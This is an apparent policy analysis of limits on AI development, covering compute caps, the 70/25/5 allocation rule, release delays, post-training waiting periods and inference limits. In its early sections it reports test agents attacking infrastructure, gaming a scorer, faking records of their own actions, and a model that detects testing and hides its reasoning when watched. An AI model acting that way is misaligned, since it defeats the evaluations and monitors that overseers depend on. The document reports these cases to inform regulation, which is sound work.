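Better isolation and monitoring would have addressed the cause more directly. OpenAI had systems for detecting misbehaviour but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after the event, but if it is roughly right, the July failure had more to do with how the company ran its experiments than with the number of agents.

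### How small risks add up

Suppose a regulator approves any model whose chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 1%, and 20 models pass with exactly that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The regulator applied its standard correctly to each model but accepted a total risk that it might have rejected as a single decision.

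In practice the risks are unlikely to be independent, because developers derive several models from one original, train them by similar methods and put them through similar tests. If all 20 models would fail in the same circumstances, the chance that at least one fails is only 1%. In an intermediate case, suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a shared flaw makes all the models fail, and each model also has a 0.5% chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each model's risk is still about 1%, but with 20 separate causes and one shared cause, the chance that at least one model fails is 1 − 0.995^21, or about 10%.

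The expected number of failures is 20 × 1%, or 0.2, in all these cases. Correlation makes it less likely that any model fails, but more likely that several fail if one does. If one failure would be as bad as 20, as with human extinction, correlation makes the group of models safer. If the damage from each failure adds up, correlation doesn't change the expected damage. Failures that happen together may do more harm than separate ones, because responders have to deal with them all at once.

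A regulator could respond by setting a stricter standard for each model. To keep the combined risk of 20 independent models at 1%, each model's risk would have to stay below about 0.05%. The regulator would need to know roughly how many models to expect and be able to measure very small risks. Even if testers could count catastrophes like ordinary failures, they would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and about 6,000 to be equally confident that it was below 0.05%. The trials would also have to resemble real use. For advanced AI, the regulator would have to rely mostly on judgement to tell a 1% risk from a 0.05% risk.

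### When the tests mislead

A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so a good result is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use. In the July incident, the agents often wrote about the scoring in their reasoning. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how its developer trains or evaluates it in order to get a higher score. Most of the agents involved had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. In many cases, they continued the attack because they expected this check.

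Some agents also faked entries in the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they saw were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. The researchers could not rule out having missed more careful fakes.

Results also depend heavily on test conditions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Testers therefore need to run a model without its safeguards to learn what it can do, and with them to learn how customers' versions are likely to behave. If the company's own researchers run the model without safeguards, a pass with safeguards on gives little assurance about that internal use.

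Besides the score, reviewers can read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI uses automated monitors to do this, and they were very effective at flagging the activity when it later ran them on records from the July tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results. The method depends on written reasoning that reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is harder to monitor, so this check may be weakening as models become more capable.

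Examiners can reduce the chance of wrongly passing a model by using tests the developer has not seen, combining several methods and inspecting training records. But regulators will probably use similar methods on every model, so a blind spot in those methods could make all 20 of the 1% estimates in the earlier calculation too low.

### Which gaps an aggregate limit would close

A cap on all of a company's compute would cover inference and internal work as well as training, whether or not the company planned to release the model. It would not rely on test results, so a model could not evade it by recognising that it was being tested. A cap on training compute alone would leave inference unlimited. Neither cap would cover the compute customers use to run models on their own machines, and Ansari points out that developers can increasingly compress capable models enough to run on consumer hardware.

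Even the broader cap would have done little to prevent the July attack, because so few agents were involved. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents kept one chip busy for five days at 10^15 FLOP a second. Together they would have used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 0.01% of the yearly allowance of the hypothetical company from earlier, if its total were halved to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even at 100 chips per agent, the share would be only about 1%. The research model's work would count toward the cap, but the cap would not reveal that the model was dangerous or keep its copies apart.

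A compute cap also limits accumulated risk only loosely, because a company can use the same amount of compute to train one large model or many small ones. A limit on total risk, such as the AI Futures Project's 1% a month for each company, would address accumulation. But it would require an estimate of the danger from each model, so it would depend on the same fallible tests as model-by-model review.

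## How would a limit on total compute work?

How much compute a company can put into AI research depends on how many chips it can get and how it divides them between research and other work. Governments could limit the supply of chips or data centres, the size of any one training run, or the amount or share of its compute that a company uses for research.

### Limits on chips and data centres

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could count the chips as they leave the factory. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML supplies the lithography machines needed to make those processors, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute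 and want to halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty would let its governing council, initially the United States and China, limit the yearly production of AI chips. Countries could replace old chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also propose production quotas, along with a global registry to track chips from the factory to their users.

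A supply cap works even if nobody knows what a particular chip is doing, but it lets a company divide its existing chips as it likes. If a government froze the hypothetical company's capacity at 10^28 FLOP a year, the company could stop serving customers and raise capability research from 60% of its compute to 90%.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* proposes a blunter supply limit. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that also covers "upgrading" and allows only a later law to end the moratorium. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.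 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June 2026.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a pause in AI development. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres and build new ones abroad. The IFP calls broad bans of this kind poorly reasoned, because they would slow AI research but also keep people from using AI to solve other problems. The blogger felipecalerof objects in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a moratorium affects deployment as much as research. It would also affect specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little danger.

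### Caps on training runs

A cap on each training run does not limit total compute, since a company can do many runs. Scher and colleagues therefore combine the cap with control of large clusters, the groups of linked chips that big runs need.

The proposed treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's duties begin and a thousandth of what the hypothetical company's flagship takes. Developers could train existing models further, using no more than 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese on-site inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

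Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore be used to train small models, but training a forbidden one would take years.

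These numbers are based on 2025 algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, inspectors would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years to get the same assurance. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research into AI methods, although they recognise that such bans are normally a bad idea.

The treaty also depends on governments acting early, because it restricts training but largely leaves inference alone. That makes sense only if existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control inference too, and more invasively. In September 2026, Amodei claimed that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, which suggests that this point may be close.

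### Caps on research compute

Final training runs use only about a tenth of AI companies' research and development compute, according to felipecalerof. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and failed runs. The estimate comes mainly from one laboratory in one year, so the true share may vary a lot. If the estimate is roughly right, a cap on training runs would not restrict most research compute, including the experiments companies use to find better algorithms.

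felipecalerof would cap the total that each company can use for research in a year, and add a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. The cap is for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as a model that escapes human control. The tax is for harms that grow more gradually and that society needs time to adapt to. It would let the most valuable research continue and raise money for the government, but it would lose force as companies became willing to pay more for compute. A separate cap on individual training runs would keep a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model. Companies could earn a higher research cap with an approved *safety case*, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that they can manage the risks of faster progress.

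Someone would have to decide what counts as research. Running a model to do a company's own accounts is probably not research, but running one to produce training data probably is. felipecalerof suggests counting any compute that the company controls and whose results help its research. The regulator would also have to add up the compute of related companies, because otherwise a developer could split itself in two and get two allowances. Even then, a cap at the same level for every company would restrict only the leaders and let their competitors catch up.

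### The compute allocation rule

A research cap leaves companies to decide what to do with the chips they can no longer use for research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that would make much of that decision for them. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% could go to capability research, including training, experiments and running models for the company's own use. The percentages are examples, and the group expects the government to adjust them as it measures the models' capabilities.

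One problem with the safety minimum is that much research improves both safety and capability. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The company knows far more about its research than a regulator does, and has a reason to call as much of it as possible safety work.

The AI Futures Project would largely avoid this judgement by requiring publication. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all the compute and then give the results to its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work. By default, it would publish all the code and results from work run with the safety share, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any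 gains in capability became public. A company could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations.

Publication may discourage researchers from testing their company's best models and methods if doing so would reveal them. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it towards 25% only once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much progress in capability. Alternatively, auditors could judge for themselves whether the work was safety research and estimate how much it would help the company's main models.

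Even with full publication, a company could meet the minimum with large experiments that teach nobody much. Publication removes a reason to present capability research as safety research, but it doesn't motivate the company to do good safety research. Outsiders could at least see that the work was poor and complain.

Developers could get around the customer minimum too, either by selling inference to a friendly firm that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back, or by training on records of their customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they save while serving customers.

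The group sees a 100% customer minimum, which would pause training, as a stopgap that the government could impose quickly while it prepares rules for training to resume. A company would have to leave idle any compute that its customers did not use. Adding a safety minimum during a pause would be desirable but harder, because some safety research also improves capability.

### Percentages and absolute limits

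Under the 70/25/5 split, the hypothetical company's compute for capability research falls from 6 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, a factor of 12. The effective cut may be smaller. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that published safety research helps capability as much as another 5% of compute would. On that assumption, the company has the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP a year for capability research, a sixfold cut.

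Because the rule sets a percentage, the permitted amount grows with the company's total capacity. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the 5% share returns to 6 × 10^27 FLOP after about 2.7 years, since 2.5^2.7 is about 12. Under an absolute cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the permitted amount would never return to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The table shows the compute for capability research under each rule, in units of 10^27 FLOP a year.

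| Years after the rule starts | Company's total | 60% for research, no rule | 5% for research | Absolute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 156 | 94 | 7.8 | 0.5 |

The percentage rule keeps research compute at a twelfth of what it would otherwise be, which puts it about 2.7 years behind. Under the absolute cap, the gap widens every year. Neither rule holds the models' capabilities at a set level, because algorithms continue to improve.

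Under the 5% rule, a company that wants one more chip for capability research has to add 20 chips in total and find customers for 14 of them. This is expensive but possible, so the rule may encourage companies to expand. An absolute cap gives them no such incentive. A percentage rule also favors companies with many customers. A new laboratory with no product to sell could do almost no capability research under it unless the government exempted small developers.

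### Checking how companies use their chips

An allocation rule that allows only a small share of compute for research requires accurate checks. If the hypothetical company used another 5% of its total compute for capability research and reported it as customer service, it would double that research.

The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a limit if penalties were harsh. It would prefer outside or government auditors who work inside the company with the access of a privileged employee. They would check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that, and that the company was not training on the results. felipecalerof notes that companies already track their compute carefully, so auditors could start from internal records. For a rough check, they could subtract customer use from the total and compare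 the remainder with the research compute the company reports. This fails if the company lies about customer use. A large training run is harder to disguise, which is another reason to cap training runs.

Auditors also need a legal right to enter AI companies. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's proposal, one reader objected that the only working example of employee-level access is the evaluator METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which Anthropic can end. Another replied that bank examiners have had such access by law for decades. Congress would probably have to extend that legal model to AI companies.

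Countries would find it harder to check each other, because a government can help hide the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the company's reported work to see whether it gives the same results.

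Inspectors could also make the chips less suitable for training. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so slow cables could restrict a site to inference. But that site could still contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, inference produces the model's attempts at each task, and another site could train on them.

Better tools could reduce the need for inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that enforce a FLOP limit themselves or stop working without a renewed licence, but acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready. Drawing on an earlier study, Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable government. The IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. Until such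 tools exist, a limit within one country is much easier to enforce than a treaty, because the government can send auditors into companies and punish those that lie.

### Legal authority in the United States

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could make companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". It says some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, but does not identify a law that would support the rest. For limits on the supply of compute, it mentions the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

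The Biden administration has already applied the Defense Production Act to AI, using the information-gathering powers in Title VII for its 2023 order that made developers report large training runs. Using Title I, which lets the government compel companies to act, would be a much bigger step. In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act, apparently meaning Title I. A Lawfare analysis, also carried by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), concluded that the legality of such an order would depend on exactly what the government demanded, and that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories are an awkward fit for a dispute over AI safeguards.

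The Defense Production Act may be a poor fit for a compute limit. The reader who made the fullest legal objection to the AI Futures Project's proposal argued that the act exists to make factories produce more, and that using it to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose. An order to reserve compute for defence work would be closer to that purpose than an order to serve ordinary customers or leave chips idle. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes the act as an important tool for AI policy but recommends using its allocation power only in something like an emergency. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that Biden lacked authority even for some parts of his executive order on AI. Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so a plan that relies on it needs a further extension.

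The same reader considered the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict transactions during a declared emergency. The Supreme Court had recently ruled 6–3 that this law does not authorise tariffs in peacetime, and the reader expected judges to be equally sceptical of using it against AI research. The reader estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another commenter replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the 11 September 2001 attacks and during the Covid pandemic, and that officials had already put pressure on AI companies in 2026 without clear legal authority.

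These blog comments carry no legal authority, but the objection identifies a real gap in the proposal that the reply does not fill. Companies may give in to informal pressure for a few weeks, as they did over particular models, but a rule that cut their research compute by a factor of 12 for years would give them a strong reason to sue. A lasting limit would almost certainly need a new law.

### What the limits would cost

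Critics of taxes on AI compute argue against making compute scarce on economic grounds. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation lowers prices, which increases spending, investment and eventually employment. It recommends that the government help workers adapt instead of slowing AI. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that more expensive computing would harm American productivity and competitiveness, and cites a Brookings study that compared such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

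The argument applies well to supply caps and data-centre moratoria, which would make compute more expensive for hospitals and software firms as well as for AI laboratories. It applies much less to the allocation rule, under which the hypothetical company's compute for customers rises from 3 × 10^27 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The company would probably have to cut its prices to sell that much compute. If it still could not sell enough, it would have to leave chips idle or reduce its other uses further to meet the 70% minimum.

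Customers would instead lose out later, because better models would arrive more slowly. The IFP says a decision to slow AI should not be taken lightly, since more advanced systems might speed up economic growth and help find new cures. Its plan to move compute from the riskiest research into wider use of existing AI and specialised tools would offset some of the loss. Slower research progress could also reduce a company's future sales and make investors less willing to pay for new data centres.

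Scher and colleagues propose exemptions to reduce the burden of their much stricter treaty. Companies could keep running existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving cars, medicine or safety tests. Each exemption would require someone to judge what a model is for, which a numerical cap otherwise avoids.

### What happens when a limit ends

A limit on research does not stop companies from acquiring chips, so they may be able to expand research very quickly when the limit ends. The AI Futures Project calls this stock of compute "dry tinder". If the government lifted the 5% rule after three years, the hypothetical company could return to a 60% research share and increase its research compute 12-fold almost at once. If the government lifted an absolute cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the increase would be nearly 190-fold. Under the allocation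 rule, the company would have to take most of those chips away from paying customers, which might make the expansion slower than if the chips had been idle.

felipecalerof argues that this makes short, early pauses nearly useless. During a six-month pause on training, chips and algorithms would continue to improve, and progress afterwards would be faster than usual until it had made up most of the lost ground. The time gained would also come too early, before researchers could study models close to the dangerous level. felipecalerof prefers a longer slowdown that continues while models pass through the stage at which safety work is most useful. That has its own difficulty. As the gap between permitted and possible models grows, more companies and countries become able to break the limit, and they have more to gain from doing so.

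The jump might be smaller than these calculations imply. felipecalerof notes that several years of weaker demand could slow how fast chips improve, because manufacturers learn by producing in quantity. But demand might not weaken if AI companies still want more compute than they can get.

Supply caps have an advantage here because nobody can release chips that do not exist. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling so that existing AI services could keep running. A data-centre moratorium offers less protection because companies could stockpile chips or install them abroad.

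### Would the limits slow progress much?

A limit on total compute may well slow AI progress by less than it cuts compute. A company with fewer chips would drop its least promising experiments first, so a 12-fold cut in research compute should reduce discoveries by less than a factor of 12. If discoveries grew with the square root of compute, for example, the company would still make 29% as many as before. Its staff would also continue to have ideas, and could learn from research that other companies and universities publish. Developers under a cap on training runs might build products from several smaller models. Foreign companies outside the rule would continue as before.

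One reply to sceptics of compute limits is that ideas are of limited use without the chips to test them. felipecalerof gives the example of having models reason at length before they answer, which would not have worked on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, however many experiments researchers had run. If many of the best methods work only on large models, a cap on training runs would slow the search for algorithms as well as the growth of models. A cap on research compute would slow both more directly. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest against data-centre moratoria and training caps that don't restrict other research, and weaker against a large cut in research compute.

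Foreign competition limits how long a purely American rule could last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and would have less to copy. Both estimates are rough, but even the longer one is far shorter than the 2.7 years in the example.

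The AI Futures Project also concedes that a constant percentage gives most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. To do that, the government would have to tighten the limit as models improved, which would require reliable measurements of what models can do, including unreleased models.

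## Can rules limit how models are released and used?

Compute limits restrict what a company needs to build new models. Rules can also restrict the models it has already built, and people use "deployment limit" for three very different rules of this kind. A release delay keeps a finished model from the public for a time, but the developer can still use it for research. A waiting period keeps the developer from using the model in its own AI research for a time, but the developer can still sell it. A limit on inference caps the total work that models do, or the number of agents running at once.

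### Delaying a release

Delaying a model's release gives testers more time to examine it and potential victims more time to prepare. If a model is good at finding software flaws, for example, software companies can use it to repair their own products before attackers get access to it. The companies need early access to do this, so a model that only its developer can use helps them little.

The extra time may run out when a rival releases a comparable model. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter post critical of the company. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that every week of delay lets rivals win over customers, investors and researchers,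 so no company wants to be the first to slow down. A legally required delay for every developer would remove much of this pressure.

More testing also helps only if the results can extend the delay. In 80,000 Hours' account of OpenAI's Astra model, the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

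A release delay need not slow the growth of capability inside the company, because staff can use the unreleased model to help build the next one. The delay may even free compute for that work. Suppose the hypothetical company had planned to use a third of its customer compute to serve the new flagship. If it moved that compute to capability research, research's share of total compute would rise from 60% to 70%, an increase of about 17%. Lost sales would leave the company less money for chips, but only later.

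Anthropic recently postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Tech Trenches objects that the products that mattered for sales arrived on schedule, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

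### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

The main worry behind waiting periods is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement, the successor builds another, and so on. Amodei does not think AI can do this yet, but expects it may be able to soon.

Anthropic's 14-day trial starts when training ends and covers each model that advances the frontier. Amodei proposes a legally required initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. According to Diario TI, this wait would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones. Mynavi News explains that it would give human researchers time to study the new model.

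The AI Futures Project would make companies wait much longer, and its best guess is nine months. It also considered banning the use of any model above a fixed capability level for AI research. It thinks a US-only ban would have to set that level fairly high to be feasible.

These rules impose a waiting period on each model, but they are meant to slow the development of the whole series of models. The wait is the same for harmless and harmful models, so nobody has to judge whether a model is dangerous. It lengthens each cycle in which one model helps to build the next.

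The table applies the proposals to a developer that finishes a new model every 120 days. The third column assumes the extreme case where a model could build its successor in one day once the rule let it begin. The last column shows the most time each wait could add over six generations of models, the number used in Häggström's (2026) criticism of the 14-day trial, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

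| Wait after training | Share of each 120-day cycle without the newest model | Most generations a year if building takes one day | Most delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 24 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 50% | 6 | 12 months |
| 90 days | 75% | 4 | 18 months |
| 9 months | 100% | 1.3 | 4.5 years |

The delays in the last column are upper limits, because a company could do nothing during each wait and then follow its original schedule. In practice its staff and older models would keep working, so it would lose less time. Häggström, who wants the companies to stop rather than slow down, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the 14-day offer. His criticism is partly justified, since 14 days would add at most twelve weeks over six generations, but the wait would still prevent the extreme case of a new model every day.

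A fixed wait has more effect when models improve faster. If new models arrive every 120 days, researchers under the nine-month rule work with a model two or three generations behind the newest. If new models arrive every 30 days, the permitted model is nine generations behind. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the rule to matter most if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. It suggests that people who doubt this may accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

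Using its own forecasting model, the group also projects that, compared with its compute allocation rule, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress while models are relatively weak and slower progress once they are strong. That is closer to the timing the group prefers, but nobody has yet tried the rule.

The AI Futures Project sees two further advantages. The rule would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own goals. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them for research, so outsiders would learn what a model can do before it speeds up development. A long release delay weakens this second advantage because the company has a model that outsiders cannot examine. A regulator that wanted both delays could, for instance, allow two months for tests before release and require another seven before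 the company uses the model for AI research.

### Would a wait slow progress much?

A waiting period can only remove the part of progress that comes from using the newest models. A November 2026 METR study, based on extensive access to Anthropic, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, attributes the acceleration mainly to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

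Sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* note that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on compute has grown faster than its models' capabilities. If compute explains most of the acceleration, a waiting period would slow progress much less than a cap on research compute. A company under a waiting period could still use all its chips for research, as long as older models did the work.

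Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and now works at OpenAI, objects more broadly. He supports laws that keep humans in practical control of AI development, but warns against policies that "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI", a long-standing practice in the field. Diario TI reports that Amodei also distinguishes AI assistance from full recursive self-improvement. Yet his proposed wait would apply to both, because it would also stop a new model from helping a human engineer build the next frontier model. A law that required humans to make specified decisions would match the stated danger more closely. But inspectors could check a model's age more easily than they could tell whether a person had made a decision or merely approved the AI's recommendation.

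### Safety exemptions and the definition of AI research

New models may be the most useful for safety research, and a complete ban on using them would hold that research back too. Anthropic's trial lets staff use a model for safety, alignment and security work as soon as the company clears it for internal use, and Amodei's proposed law has a similar exemption. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, and that outsiders cannot see whether the company follows the rule.

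The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit. It also suggests combining the waiting period with its minimum share of compute for published safety research. Companies could then do AI safety research only within that share.

Auditors would need to decide whether a model is conducting or assisting AI research. The group thinks this "seems doable with some iteration" but does not set out a method. Designing a new training algorithm clearly counts as AI research, unlike drafting a press release. It is harder to classify a case where a company uses a new model to repair the software that schedules jobs on its chips. The software serves customers but also runs experiments, so better scheduling would speed up research.

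Records of who asked the model to do what, and for which project, would settle many cases. Auditors could use AI systems to read these records. The AI Futures Project notes that a company can shut down such a system and wipe its memory afterwards, which protects trade secrets better than a human auditor's promise of confidentiality. Human auditors may not get the access they need. thezvi says AI companies have not given embedded evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

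A simpler rule would bar all internal use of a new model during the wait, except for listed tests. Auditors could then check whether anyone had used the model without having to classify the work. The company would also lose the model's help with accounting and customer service, which may be a reasonable sacrifice for 14 days but a large one for nine months.

The clock also needs a clear starting point. Companies often keep training a model after they start using it, so a developer could declare training finished early and treat later improvements as minor updates. Under Amodei's version, which covers only much more capable models, a developer could also advance in many small steps that each fall short of the definition. A regulator could restart the clock whenever a model's measured capability had risen by a set amount since the last wait, but the rule would then depend on capability tests,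 which a simple age limit does not require.

### Limits on total inference or agents

A limit on total inference would restrict how much work AI systems do, whichever models they use. It could slow automated research by reducing the number of model copies running, and limit harms that grow with use. A rule that reserves a minimum share of compute for outside customers has nearly the opposite effect, because it requires a company to run models for others.

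Suppose a rule capped the hypothetical company's inference at 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, the amount it now uses for customers. An agent that keeps one chip busy all year at 10^15 FLOP a second uses about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the company could run about 95,000 such agents. If better software let each agent do the same work with a tenth of the compute, the cap would allow 950,000. A cap on the number of agents would prevent that increase, but the company could still get more from each agent by giving it more time to reason or using a more capable model.

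Ansari examined which tools could support rules on inference. The September 2026 taxonomy covers twenty measures that monitor AI use, verify reports about it or restrict it. Ansari rates fifteen as deployable now, two as two to three years away, two as five to ten years away and one as speculative. The table lists some of the measures that matter most for a total limit.

| Measure | Rating | Grounds |
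|---|---|---|
| Counting the text each request uses | Deployable now | Providers already do this for billing |
| Limiting each customer's rate of use | Deployable now | Providers already set quotas |
| Linking requests to an identified account | Deployable now | Providers already keep such records |
| Classifying work by which parts of a model it activates | 2–3 years | The data exist inside the provider, but none makes them available |
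| Running models in sealed hardware that can prove which model ran | 2–3 years | The hardware exists, but the main inference services do not offer it |
| Cryptographic proof that a stated model produced an output | 5–10 years | Far too slow and costly for frontier models |
| Measuring the energy each request uses | Speculative | No provider offers it |

Ansari's "deployable" rating means only that at least one major provider already uses a measure's underlying technology commercially. The evidence is mostly documentation published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty measures, giving the same rating to five and differing by one point on the other two. The ratings are therefore a fair guide to what technology providers sell, but they do not establish that a regulator could rely on that technology.

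Existing quotas also apply to each customer and do not limit total use. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's upper tiers allowed a customer 4,000 requests a minute. A thousand such customers could send 4 million requests a minute without breaking any limit, and one customer could open several accounts. To limit the total, a regulator would have to give each provider an overall allowance and check its total metered use. Existing technology is largely sufficient for this if the provider is honest. It is less clear whether the same meters would record use by a developer's own agents, because Ansari studied commercial services rather than internal research.

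Ansari also rated each measure against people who might try to defeat it. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against users with few resources, but only three were adequate against users with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the models itself, none was adequate and seventeen were ineffective. Ansari still gave quotas a partial rating in that case, arguing that a state must go through commercial platforms to reach commercial scale. That rating seems generous because a government with enough chips and a copy of the model would not need the platforms. Many small services in different countries could also together run a large amount of inference without any single regulator noticing.

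Privacy is another obstacle. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring for enforcement. Enforcing a limit on total computing requires less information than searching for dangerous requests, because a provider can report how much computing it did without revealing what anyone asked. But regulators would need to know more about the requests if they wanted to exempt medical research or safety work from the limit.

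### Regulating particular uses

Lawmakers can also regulate uses of AI rather than models or compute. The EU AI Act sets duties for AI used in hiring, lending and other sensitive areas, in addition to its rules for general-purpose models. The argument for regulating uses is that the same model can do very different amounts of harm depending on whether it plans a holiday or controls a chemical plant. A rule for chemical plants would cover any AI system that controls one, even a small system far below any compute threshold, and inspectors who already know the industry could enforce it. Harmless uses would continue, which would address Ball's concern that fear of self-improving AI could lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine.

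The drawback is that duties move from a few developers to many more businesses. According to Ansari, thousands of companies build products on models from a handful of providers, and even similar safeguards work differently from one provider to the next. For instance, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, while OpenAI offers a separate free service that customers call to check text. A hospital that used both would have to show that each met the same rule, although it knows much less about the models than their developers do.

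Providers can take on some of this work by filtering outputs, limiting which tools an agent may use and suspending accounts. These controls work best against ordinary customers. Ansari notes that someone who can retrain a model may remove its built-in safeguards, although filters and account controls that the provider runs separately can keep working. Criminals who run a model on their own machines would not face those filters or account controls. A law against using AI to make a biological weapon would also add little deterrence for people already willing to break the law against making one.

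Rules for customers' uses don't cover dangers that arise before a model has customers, such as the July attack on Hugging Face or the theft of an unreleased model's weights. Lawmakers could cover some of these dangers by treating AI research as a regulated use, with the developer as the user. A waiting period is a rule of this kind. It would not have prevented the July attack, because the attack began during a test and the proposed waiting periods generally allow tests.

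## Should the rules apply to the developer as a whole?

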